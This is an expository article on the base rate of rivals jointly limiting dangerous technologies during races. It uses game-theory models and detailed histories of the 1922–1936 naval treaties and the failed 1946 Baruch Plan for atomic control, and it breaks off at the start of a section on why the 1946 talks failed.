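# How often rival governments and firms have jointly controlled a dangerous technology during a race

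## What counts as coordination, as a race and as success

Arms control is a form of cooperation in which rivals limit the kinds, numbers or uses of their weapons, by open or unspoken agreement. Governments have attempted it on a large scale since at least 1899. The Hague Conferences of 1899 and 1907 produced bans on expanding "dum-dum" bullets, poison gas and bombs dropped from balloons, and later negotiations covered battleships, nuclear tests, missiles and germ weapons. Competing scientists and firms have tried something similar with gene splicing, ozone-depleting chemicals and, since 2023, the most capable AI models. All these attempts are evidence about how often rivals racing for a dangerous technology manage to limit it together.

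Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, used "cooperation" to mean conscious coordination of policy. Rivals need it only when both would gain from mutual restraint but each would still rather cheat than be cheated. That excludes Harmony, where each side restrains itself whatever the other does, as a firm does when it drops a product that no longer sells. It also excludes Deadlock, where at least one side prefers an unlimited race to mutual limits, so no bargain is possible. Oye advised analysts who see conflict to suspect Deadlock before asking why the rivals missed a bargain, and those who see cooperation to suspect Harmony. Forced disarmament does not count either. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race* excludes the disarmament that the United Nations imposed on Iraq in the 1990s, on the ground that arms control means reciprocal restraint.

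The natural unit to count is the episode, meaning one serious attempt by two or more rivals to limit a particular technology together. An attempt that failed because of Deadlock still counts as a failed episode, since outsiders could rarely have known the rivals' true preferences when it began.

### Choosing the denominator

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases, called the reference class, that ended in a given way. Forecasters use it as a starting estimate for a new case. People who agree on the history often disagree about a base rate because they include different cases in the reference class.

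Suppose, as an invented example, that historians agree on a list of 40 races for dangerous technologies. Somebody seriously proposed a joint limit in 16 of them, 8 of the proposals became signed agreements, and 6 of those agreements held. Joint control then succeeded in 6 of 8 signed agreements (75%), 6 of 16 proposals (about 38%) and 6 of 40 races (15%). A diplomat with a signed treaty should start from an estimate of 75%, one about to propose a limit from 38%, and someone watching a race in which nobody has yet proposed one from 15%.

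Writers on treaties have often used the denominator that gives the highest success rate. By the mid-1990s a group of scholars had found that states generally comply with the agreements they sign, with little enforcement. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) took this finding seriously but rejected the inference that enforcement matters little. States choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to be broken repeatedly. They imagined a school board member who finds no more wrong notes at concerts in a district that has cut rehearsals by 75% and concludes that rehearsals are useless, when the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

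Downs and colleagues defined a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their worked example, two countries that would otherwise charge tariffs of 100% consider cutting them together. For a 5% cut, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to deter cheating. Beyond a cut of about 37%, even the threat of permanent retaliation fails, because the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. A history of 5% cuts would therefore show excellent compliance but be weak evidence about whether a 30% cut would hold.

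Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, instead compare agreements with all the arming that states do, which took about 2.2% of world output in 2016. By that measure, they call arms control "exceedingly rare". Both descriptions can be right, because states mostly keep the limits they accept but accept few of them.

A reference class also misleads if researchers chose its cases by outcome. In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985) drew their examples from arms races that did not end in war. They reprinted a list of eight by the political scientist Samuel Huntington, from France against England in 1840 to the United States against the Soviet Union after 1946. This sample suited their purpose of comparing ways to ease a race, but it cannot be used to calculate a success rate because it leaves out the races that ended in war.

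Counting episodes gives a success rate per attempt. This rate will be higher than the chance that a randomly chosen race ends in joint limits, because it leaves out races in which nobody tried. It probably also overstates how often attempts succeed, because proposals that fail early leave fewer records than treaties do.

### When a race is acute

Rivals are under acute race pressure when they know of each other's work, expect a lead to matter greatly, and see capability change within months or a few years. All three conditions have to hold. A count has to separate these cases from unhurried negotiations over weapons that neither side much wants, which are a poor guide to what happens in a hard race.

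Parallel efforts become a race when each side knows of the other's work and tries to match or overtake it. Two countries that buy more weapons for unrelated reasons are not racing. *Arms Control and Arms Race* adds that war between the parties must be possible, so its definition excludes competing chipmakers. The test of race pressure drops that condition, because firms and laboratories can push each other into danger without any prospect of fighting.

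People who agree on all the technical facts can still disagree about how much a lead is worth. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, recalled the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead. Advocates thought that if the Soviet Union got there first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The value of a lead also matters for AI agreements. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considered a deal in which the United States and China would declare and monitor large training runs, and found it plausible only while neither side expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. If a large lead gives a decisive advantage, the side that is behind may welcome monitoring, but the leader has no reason to take part.

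The speed of a race matters because negotiation takes time. The American stockpile grew from roughly 1,000 nuclear warheads in 1955 to 18,000 in 1960 and 32,000 by 1967. If diplomats had opened talks on warhead numbers in 1955 and taken five years to finish, the stockpile would have been about 18 times as large by the end.

Critics of arms control have long argued that it is easiest to achieve when it is least needed. Their best example is the START I treaty of 1991, in which Washington and Moscow agreed to cut deployed strategic nuclear weapons by 30 to 40%. Such cuts had been impossible during decades of hostility, but by 1991 the Cold War was nearly over. Defenders reply that negotiation can itself improve relations by teaching rivals about each other and reducing exaggerated fears. They may be right, but a treaty signed as a rivalry ends is poor evidence of what rivals can do during one.

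### What counts as success

People want different things from arms control, so they disagree about whether it has worked. *The Purposes of Arms Control* traces the disagreement to rival theories of war. Those who blame military interests and arms makers want disarmament. Those who blame weapons that reward striking first want stability through limits on those weapons. Those who blame aggressive states want an advantage over them, and may favour a treaty because it binds the other side more tightly. Judgements of the 1987 INF Treaty depend on which standard is used. Disarmament advocates praise it for eliminating a whole category of weapons, yet it covered only land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and bound only two countries.

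Three questions help judge success. Did the rivals reach an agreement? Did it limit the most advanced versions of the technology? Did it last ten years, or until the race ended? These questions avoid most of the disagreement among scholars about why wars start, which makes it hard to settle whether a treaty prevented one.

To count here, an agreement has to include the parties whose race it is meant to restrain. By 2007, 155 states had joined the Ottawa convention against landmines, but the United States, Russia and China had stayed out. The convention is a real achievement in clearing mines, but it provides very little evidence of rivals restraining one another.

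The leading edge is the part of a technology where rivals are currently racing, rather than an older or less valued part. Asking whether an agreement covered the leading edge separates hard coordination from easy coordination, as depth does for treaties in general. In 1963, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union banned some nuclear tests but not underground ones, which, as Daley points out, were the kind that required intrusive checking. The leading edge can also move after an agreement is signed, as it did when the naval powers that stopped building battleships in 1922 shifted effort into aircraft carriers.

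An agreement counts as a success if it holds for ten years or until the race ends. Ten years is a convention, chosen because it is longer than most governments last and, in a fast race, long enough for several rounds of new equipment. The end of the race is included to allow for limits that lapse because nobody wants the weapon any more. A treaty that is formally in force has not held if a party is secretly building what it forbids. If an agreement is less than ten years old and the race is still running, it is too early to say whether it has succeeded.

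### Why rivals who would both gain still race

Two sides may fail to get a limit even when both would be better off with one. Game theorists model this problem with two players. Each decides whether to restrain itself or race, without knowing what the other will do. Jervis set out two versions. The tables below rank the four outcomes from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), with A's ranking first and B's second.

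Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **A races** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

If B restrains itself, A gets its first choice by racing and only its second by restraining itself too. If B races, A gets its third choice by racing and its fourth by restraining itself. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get their third choice, although both would have got their second if they had restrained themselves. The name "prisoner's dilemma" comes from a story about two suspects who each gain by informing on the other, so both inform and serve longer sentences than if both had stayed silent.

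Stag hunt:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

In a stag hunt, the best outcome for each side is mutual restraint. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag if all of them stay at their posts. If one runs after a rabbit, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Similarly, each side in a race will restrain itself if it trusts the other to do the same. Neither has anything to gain by exploiting the other, but each will still race if it fears that the other will.

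How much trust a stag hunt requires depends on how bad it is to be the only one who cooperates. Suppose A values joint restraint at 4, racing while B restrains at 3, both racing at 2, and restraining while B races at 1. If *p* is the probability that B restrains, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so A should restrain itself whenever *p* is above one half. If the worst outcome is worth −10 instead of 1, A needs to be more than 92% sure that B will restrain. A party that can't survive being exploited will therefore race even if it prefers joint restraint and trusts its rival. Jervis held that this fear of exploitation, more than anything else, drives the security dilemma, in which one state's measures for its own safety make others less safe.

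In a stag hunt, a rival will hold back if it has convincing evidence that the other side is doing the same. In a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, it would still do better by cheating, so cooperation requires changing the payoffs or arranging for the game to continue. Rivals who expect to meet again can play tit-for-tat, answering restraint with restraint and cheating with cheating, so each must weigh the immediate gain from cheating against later losses.

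Oye said this remedy works only if the rivals expect to go on dealing with each other, care about later rounds, and play rounds that don't greatly alter the payoffs of the next. He thought the last condition quite restrictive. Annual military budgets come close to meeting it, but a surprise attack changes what both sides can do afterwards. A technology that gives its first owner a lasting lead looks more like the surprise attack, which is a reason to expect tit-for-tat to work worst under acute race pressure. Tit-for-tat is also harder with more players, because retaliating against one cheat can hurt everyone who kept the bargain.

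Officials do not always notice that mutual restraint is an option. In a 1903 memorandum that Jervis quotes, W. G. Nicholson assessed for the British army the building of railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. He compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and favoured the British line. The memorandum left out the case in which neither built.

### Three routes to restraint

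In their 1985 study of arms races, Downs and colleagues compared three strategies a state can use to slow a rival: unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation. They asked how well each works under different preferences and several sources of uncertainty, including deliberate deception, poor intelligence, misreading the rival's moves and a state's weak control over its own moves.

A state that acts unilaterally changes what it builds without a promise in return. It might buy defensive weapons in place of offensive ones, which reduces both its own gain from a surprise attack and its rival's fear of one. The effect on the race is uncertain. Suppose one side's new defences make each of its rival's weapons 10% less effective. The rival may buy fewer, because each is now worse value, or more, because it needs more to do the same job. Downs and colleagues showed that the result depends on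 how sharply the rival's demand for military effect falls as its price rises. A unilateral step counts as part of an episode only if it is meant to prompt the rival to match it.

In tacit bargaining, each side adjusts to the other's conduct without a written agreement. The usual method is tit-for-tat, which requires governments to tell restraint from cheating and to respond in kind. Governments often lack these abilities. Oye observed that arms suppliers and defence planners resist cancelling a weapon even when the rival has cancelled one. A government that overlooks a rival's restraint, or cannot answer it, may unintentionally cause the next round of arming.

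Negotiators can define cheating, arrange inspections, and divide a large reduction into small steps so that neither side risks much at once. They still have to decide how to respond when inspectors catch a cheat, since no treaty makes punishment automatic.

Rivals face what Coe and Vaynman call the transparency–security trade-off. Inspectors must see enough to detect cheating, but the same access may expose weaknesses a rival could exploit. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that new technology does not always ease the problem, because tools that improve monitoring can also improve espionage.

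## Battleships: the naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to stop building battleships, scrap many they already had, and keep their battle fleets in a fixed ratio. They stayed within those limits until the end of 1936. The agreement covered capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers. Most admirals still expected capital ships to decide wars at sea.

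### The race after 1918

The race began during the First World War and continued after it. President Woodrow Wilson wanted "incomparably the greatest navy in the world", and Congress approved the largest naval expansion in American history. Japan's parliament voted for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers to counter the new American ships. Britain ended the war with the strongest navy, and its senior admiral, David Beatty, vowed to resign rather than surrender naval supremacy to the United States.

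The governments were under acute race pressure. They knew of each other's programmes, each feared for its trade or empire if it fell behind, and the ships under construction would outclass existing fleets within a few years.

Japan and Britain could hardly afford the naval race. The naval historian John Maurer reports in *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, published in The National Interest, that Japan's naval budget rose from about 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921, almost a third of the national budget. Japan's economy shrank by an estimated 8% or more in 1921, and Britain's by 9.7%. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who had championed the Japanese programme, said he was at his wit's end over the cost. The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, feared that the Americans would outspend Britain and might also demand harsher terms for repaying its war debts.

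The United States had the money, but many in Congress did not want to spend it on ships. Senator William Borah led a campaign for a conference with Britain and Japan, and President Warren Harding reluctantly called one. Harding expected to gain whatever happened. If the other powers refused to limit their fleets, he could blame them and ask Congress to pay for the race. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, one of the American delegates, did not believe that Britain or Japan would accept limits.

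### What the powers agreed

Harding opened the Washington conference on 12 November 1921 with a short address. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, spoke next and surprised the delegates by naming the ships that he wanted each navy to give up. The United States would scrap 15 new capital ships, two of them already launched, according to The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Hughes had overruled his own navy. Its General Board, a panel of senior officers, had proposed letting the American and British battle fleets grow to 1,000,000 tons each and the Japanese to 600,000, as *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* recounts. The final ceilings were about half as high. The treaty text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), gives these totals:

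| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The treaty also barred the signatories from starting new capital ships for ten years from the day of Hughes's speech. Britain could build two, to balance the modern ships that the Americans and Japanese were keeping, and France and Italy could start replacements from 1927.

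Each navy had six months after the treaty took effect to make its surplus ships useless for fighting, which included removing their guns, ammunition and fire-control instruments. It then had another year to finish sinking them or breaking them up. It could keep one as a target and turn two into aircraft carriers.

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The limit for a carrier was 27,000 tons, with an exception for two ships of up to 33,000. Any other warship could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns, and a navy could build as many of these as it liked. The treaty would run until at least 31 December 1936, and any party could end it for everyone by giving two years' notice.

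### Checking compliance without inspectors

The treaty provided for no inspectors. Each government had to tell the others when it authorised a replacement ship, laid the keel and completed the ship, and how large the ship would be. Rivals could check these reports against newspapers and their own intelligence.

Countries could check the limits on battleships without inspections. Shipyards took years to build a battleship, usually in the open, so a rival would have time to respond. Coe and Vaynman quote a 1932 British Admiralty assessment that inspection was "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or judging the size of their guns. French officials, who distrusted most promises of disarmament, agreed that a country could hardly lay a keel without the world knowing.

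Weight was harder to check. A spy could see that Italy was building a cruiser but not whether it would weigh 10,000 tons or 11,000. The Admiralty accepted this gap because it thought that a large excess would be noticeable. Some governments did exploit the gap. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) lists Italy's Trento and Zara classes of cruiser among the ships that exceeded the limits, along with battleships that Italy and France built in the 1930s. The extra weight made individual ships stronger but did not upset the balance among the three largest navies.

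### Reading Japan's telegrams

The hardest bargaining was over Japan's share. Japanese delegates asked for 70% of American strength in capital ships, and Hughes offered 60%. Under the final ceilings the difference came to 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size. Japanese planners thought this difference might decide a battle in the western Pacific.

Hughes had an advantage in these talks because a secret American codebreaking office, the Cipher Bureau or "Black Chamber", was reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams. Its head, Herbert Yardley, thought the most important was one that Tokyo sent on 28 November 1921. His staff had decoded it by 2 December, according to *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*. In it, Tokyo told Katō, who led the delegation, to avoid a clash with Britain and the United States and allowed him to accept 60% if pressed.

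*Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference* (Markle, 1985) follows the decoded messages day by day and describes the concessions in more detail. Katō was to try for 70%, then 65%, and then 60% in return for keeping the new battleship *Mutsu* and limiting fortifications in the Pacific. Hughes could therefore see how low a ratio Japan would accept and what it would want in exchange.

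By mid-December the three governments had agreed to almost exactly those terms. Japan accepted 60% and kept the *Mutsu*. Britain and the United States agreed not to strengthen their bases in places such as Hong Kong, Guam and the Philippines, which made it harder for either to fight near Japan. Hughes thought he was giving up little, because he did not expect Congress to pay for major bases there in peacetime.

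Yardley later compared the talks to playing stud poker after seeing the opponent's hidden card. Markle argues that the telegrams mostly confirmed what Hughes already intended to do, and the dates are consistent with this. On 27 November, the day before Tokyo sent the crucial message, Hughes told his ambassador there that he would stand by his original ratio. The ambassador had already reported that the Japanese government badly wanted an agreement. On 1 December, Katō warned Tokyo that if the conference failed, the resulting race would leave Japan with less than 60%. *The Black Chamber* (2021), a history by the US National Security Agency, calls the decoded messages "of mixed importance" but says they helped push Japan to its minimum position. Codebreaking probably won Hughes a better ratio in a treaty that Japan would have signed anyway.

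### The race moves to cruisers

The navies scrapped their ships as the treaty directed, and governments cut their naval budgets. The navies then began to compete in cruisers, the smaller and faster warships that protected trade routes and scouted for the battle fleet. The treaty had limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so navies built a new type as close as possible to the 10,000-ton limit, with 8-inch guns, at about $10 million each. In 1927 Time magazine counted 14 for Britain, 4 for Japan, 3 for France, 2 for Italy and 2 for the United States, both still under construction.

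President Calvin Coolidge called a conference at Geneva that year to extend the battleship ratio to smaller ships. France and Italy refused to take part. Britain wanted 70 cruisers to guard its sea routes and preferred smaller ones, while the Americans wanted equality with Britain and the freedom to build large ones. Japan wanted a better ratio than it had won at Washington. On the eve of the talks, an American admiral threatened Japan with a naval race backed by his country's "unlimited wealth". The conference ended without an agreement. A history by the U.S. Naval Institute blames the failure on poor preparation as well as the countries' differences, since each delegation misjudged what the others would do and no head of government staked any prestige on success. In early 1929 Congress funded 15 more cruisers and another carrier.

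The economic crash of October 1929 revived interest in a deal. The British prime minister and the American secretary of state led their countries' delegations at the London conference of 1930. An American senator, David Reed, and a Japanese ambassador, Matsudaira Tsuneo, privately worked out a compromise on cruisers. Japan accepted a long-term limit of little more than 60% of American strength in heavy cruisers, which had 8-inch guns. The Americans agreed to delay their last heavy cruisers until 1938, so that Japan would still have about 72% of their strength in 1935, when the powers were due to meet again. Japan also received almost 70% across all the smaller classes of ship.

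The London Treaty limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and it extended the ban on new battleships to the end of 1936. The United States also agreed to delay building some of its cruisers. Until the next conference, this delay let each side tell its admirals that it had protected their position.

### Japan leaves

The London compromise split the Japanese navy. Admiral Katō Kanji, who had sworn when Japan accepted 60% at Washington that war with America started that day, now led the officers who opposed any limit below 70%. The prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, needed the emperor's support to get the treaty approved. Six weeks after its approval, a gunman shot Hamaguchi, who eventually died of the wound. Katō Kanji's allies then drove the treaty's supporters out of influential posts in the navy.

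In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaties. It demanded a "common upper limit", meaning equal ceilings for the three largest navies. Britain and the United States refused, and the Japanese delegates walked out of the second London conference in January 1936. By then the conflict looked more like Deadlock than a failure of trust. The admirals who controlled Japanese naval policy preferred an unlimited race to any ratio the other powers would accept, so better monitoring would not have kept Japan in the treaties.

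The economic case for limits had also weakened. In the 1920s governments thought cutting military spending would help their economies recover. By the mid-1930s they had found that spending on warships created jobs. Years of arguing over ratios had turned the size of a navy into a measure of national standing, which made a lower ratio harder for Japan to accept.

Britain, France and the United States signed another treaty in 1936 that kept the 35,000-ton limit on battleships. It lowered the maximum gun calibre from 16 inches to 14, on condition that the other Washington signatories agreed to this by April 1937. Japan did not agree, so the limit went back to 16 inches.

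Construction sped up in both Japan and the United States. Congress had already approved more than 100 ships in 1934 to bring the American fleet up to the treaty limits. Japan laid down two 25,000-ton carriers in 1937 and 1938 and built the *Yamato* class of battleships, the most powerful in the world when they entered service. It could not hide that it was building large ships, but it kept their armour and firepower secret. In 1938 Congress authorised another carrier, and the US Navy accelerated the design of the larger *Essex* class.

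### Land and air forces: the World Disarmament Conference

While the naval limits were still in force, the much larger World Disarmament Conference met at Geneva from 1932 to 1934. It sought general limits on armaments, including armies and air forces, but failed.

Armies and aircraft were much harder to count than battleships. A country with conscription could call up trained civilians in a few weeks. Aircraft factories could serve civilian or military purposes, and a government could turn an airliner into a bomber. France feared a German revival and insisted on inspections. It had reason to think they would work, because Allied inspectors had closely checked German disarmament after 1919, and both French and British officials thought those checks had been effective.

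Britain resisted inspections because it wanted to hide a shortage of war material. Its stocks had fallen so low that the Admiralty considered the shortage safe only while other countries did not know about it. Britain had also promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help defend France against a German attack, and ministers worried that inspectors might reveal that it could not keep that promise. Coe and Vaynman treat this as a case of the transparency–security trade-off.

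The powers signed no general limits, and inspections were not the only obstacle. Germany, by then under Hitler, walked out of the talks in October 1933, and an agreement on monitoring might not have kept it there.

### How the attempts turned out

These attempts count as four episodes:

| Attempt | Did the rivals agree? | Did the limits cover the leading edge? | Did they last ten years? |
|---|---|---|---|
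| Washington, 1922: capital ships and carriers | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 1923 to 1936 |
| Geneva, 1927: cruisers and other smaller ships | No | No | No |
| London, 1930: cruisers and other smaller ships | Yes | Yes | No, about six years |
| World Disarmament Conference, 1932–34: general limits, including armies and air forces | No | No | No |

The Washington Treaty therefore counts as a success, but two doubts remain about how much it achieved. The first is whether the powers would have stopped building anyway. Winston Churchill, then Britain's finance minister, argued in 1927 that economic circumstances limited navies more than treaties did. The unpopularity of naval spending in all three countries supported his view. But no government could be sure that the others would cut back, and Harding was ready to ask Congress for more ships if the conference failed. The Americans also gave up ships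 that were already partly built. The treaty probably produced deeper and earlier cuts than the three countries would have made separately.

The other doubt is whether battleships were still the leading naval weapon. Lloyd George thought their age was over, and the American airman Billy Mitchell insisted that bombs could sink them. Most admirals disagreed, and the three navies were spending heavily on battleships when Hughes spoke, so the treaty did limit the weapon they were racing to build. It did less to restrain the aircraft carrier, which later replaced the battleship. The ceilings on carriers were far above what any navy then had, and the right to convert unfinished hulls encouraged navies to build up to those ceilings. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* and the Japanese *Akagi* and *Kaga* all began as capital ships.

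*Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982) concluded that the treaty system was vulnerable because it did not cover every region or technology. The disarmament conference of 1932 suggests that a wider agreement would have been much harder to reach.

### A race with no arms control: Britain and France, 1840 to 1866

Warships were just as easy to see in the 19th century, yet Britain and France raced for 26 years without negotiating over them. France had long accepted a navy about two-thirds the size of Britain's. After a diplomatic crisis over Syria in 1840, it set out to match the British fleet by switching from sail to steam, and Britain responded by converting its own ships faster. In 1859 France introduced the ironclad, a warship protected by iron armour, and began a large programme the next year. Britain answered with its own in 1861. By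 1866 Britain had restored its old lead of three to two.

Neither Britain nor France could hide much from the other. Richard Cobden, a British politician who opposed their naval race, said that France could no more conceal a warship under construction than build "a great hotel in secrecy in Paris". The British public still panicked three times about a French invasion.

*To Arms Control or Not* (2010) compares this race with the nuclear competition between the United States and the Soviet Union, and attributes the lack of talks to the naval rivalry being separate from the rest of Anglo-French relations. The two countries fought as allies in the Crimean War and negotiated a trade agreement while their shipyards competed, so neither government needed a naval treaty to protect its other dealings with its rival. There was also less financial pressure than in 1921. Both countries' defence spending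 fell between 1847 and 1851, in the middle of the race.

Because neither government sought a limit, this race does not count as an episode.

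## The atomic bomb: the failed plan for international control, 1946

The naval powers of 1922 could check on one another by watching shipyards, but atomic bombs were much harder to check because the plants that make explosive material for a bomb can also make fuel for a power station. In 1946 the United States proposed a far stronger form of control, in which an international authority would control the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making bomb material. The Soviet Union would not accept it, and both countries carried on with their bomb programmes. The plan is still the closest precedent for an international body with authority over the most advanced work on a technology.

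### A monopoly that would not last

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945 and was then the only country that could make them. In November, President Harry Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that no nation could keep a monopoly on the bomb. The United Nations set up a 12-member Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 to propose ways of keeping atomic energy peaceful.

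The race was already intense. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and American plants were still producing material for bombs. American estimates of how long the lead would last ranged from five to twenty years. Many officials were confident of staying ahead for at least a decade, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the negotiations. These officials felt less pressure to bargain than if they had expected the Soviet test of August 1949.

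### Why inspection alone would not work

Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee that prepared the American position. The committee gave the detailed work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, chaired the group, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was its most influential member. The other three were executives from a telephone company, Monsanto and General Electric. After seven weeks the consultants produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

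The consultants first tried to design an inspection system in which nations would promise not to build bombs, keep running their own nuclear plants, and let inspectors look for cheating. They unanimously concluded that such a system could not provide security.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued that inspection would be difficult, mainly because peaceful and military work followed the same path for most of the way from the mine to the bomb. An inspector at a lawful plant would have to work out what its owners intended to do with the product. The report cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments and accounts. Good scientists would not want to spend their careers on police work, and host countries would resent foreigners questioning their citizens.

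Inspectors would also fall behind the technology. They could not search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of, so their agency would need to know at least as much as anyone trying to evade it. Barnard and colleagues doubted that an agency with no research of its own could know that much. They also expected suspicion to lead to more cheating, since a country that feared its neighbour had a secret programme would have a strong motive to start its own.

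### An authority that would own the mines and plants

The consultants proposed making the dangerous activities illegal for nations, whatever their motive. Only an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would be allowed to carry them out. If anyone else opened a uranium mine, that alone would be a warning, and nobody would need to prove what the uranium was for.

| Activity | Who could carry it out | What the Authority could do |
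|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and thorium | The Authority only | Own or lease all useful deposits, survey countries for new ones, run mines and refineries, hold the stocks |
| Enriching uranium and making plutonium | The Authority only | Build, own and operate the plants, including the existing American ones |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority only | Do the research itself, to stay ahead of anyone trying to cheat |
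| Research reactors, reactors making isotopes and the safer power reactors | Nations and private bodies, under licence | Approve designs, lease out the fuel, visit and inspect |
| Other nuclear research | Nations and private bodies | Encourage it, take part in it and keep informed |

The Authority would have no automatic right to enter other suspicious sites. The consultants suggested it might have to present its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the country concerned to grant access. They also expected new discoveries to shift the line between dangerous and safe activities, but left open which changes the Authority could make by itself and which would need approval from the United Nations or individual governments.

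The scheme depended on uranium being the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, so controlling uranium meant controlling the whole process. The consultants admitted that the problem would be vastly harder if a bomb could start from clay or iron. Their plan for the fuel in licensed reactors was weaker. They planned to "denature" it by mixing in material that would make it unusable in a bomb without a major effort to separate it again. Zaidi and Dafoe note that denaturing does not work.

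The Authority would have no army able to defend its plants against a host country. Its charter would instead spread plants and stockpiles among nations in a "strategic balance", so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, the others could avoid a disadvantage by seizing theirs. This meant building plants that could make bomb material in other countries, including the Soviet Union.

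Barnard and colleagues set no date for ending American bomb-making. They wanted the Authority to take control of raw materials first, and left the timing of most later steps to negotiation. They reassured American readers that if the plan collapsed during the transition, the United States would still have its plants and be in a favourable position. In a covering letter, Acheson's committee added that the plan did not require production to stop at the start.

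### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants. He kept the Authority they had proposed but added punishments for violations, and he said explicitly when the United States would give up its bombs.

In his speech to the Commission on 14 June 1946, Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, listed five offences that should carry penalties fixed in advance:

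- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
- possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb
- seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or licensed
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work
- running a dangerous project without a licence or in breach of one

Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a punishment. Baruch wanted no veto over punishments for breaking this treaty. He reasoned that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, so there would be little time for debate. The consultants had relied instead on early warning and on the other countries' freedom to respond.

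Baruch also said that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over its full technical knowledge only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place. The consultants had allowed this sequence but had not insisted on it.

Zaidi and Dafoe describe a third change, a shift of mining and refining from the Authority to private industry. Baruch's speech is vaguer. He wanted uranium and thorium under the Authority's "dominion" and said the form of control would depend on the type of deposit. This left room for private mines, but the Authority would still manage the plants that made bomb material.

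### The Soviet reply and the December vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded on 19 June with a proposal that reversed the order of steps in the American plan. Countries would sign a convention against making or using atomic weapons and destroy all existing stocks within three months. Each government would punish violators under its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council would organise the exchange of scientific information and make sure countries kept to the ban, and the veto would apply to both.

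Only the United States had any bombs to destroy. The Soviet draft also did not provide for inspections, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, and Truman refused to "throw away our gun" without proof that others could not arm.

The two positions hardly moved over the next six months. On 5 December Baruch submitted conclusions and recommendations for the Commission to adopt. A Russian translation survives in Gromyko's *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (1946). The text kept the Authority, its monopoly of research on atomic explosives and the ban on using a veto to protect violators. It also let the Commission decide when one stage of the transition was complete and the next could begin.

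On 30 December the Commission approved its report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, the Soviet Union abstained on the grounds that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. Baruch's text did prohibit it and called for the disposal of all stocks, but within a treaty that would take effect in stages, whereas Gromyko wanted the ban first.

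This vote took place in the Commission, where no country had a veto, although Zaidi and Dafoe place it in the Security Council. The plan went next to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. The Council sent the matter back for further study in March 1947. The Commission reported a stalemate in May 1948, and the talks ended in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet test.

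This was one episode, and it failed on all three questions. The rivals did not reach an agreement, so no limit covered the leading edge or lasted ten years. The ten votes in favour do not change the result, because none came from the Soviet Union, the country the United States was racing.

### Why the talks failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than were necessary to produce it. The documents support some of these causes better than others.

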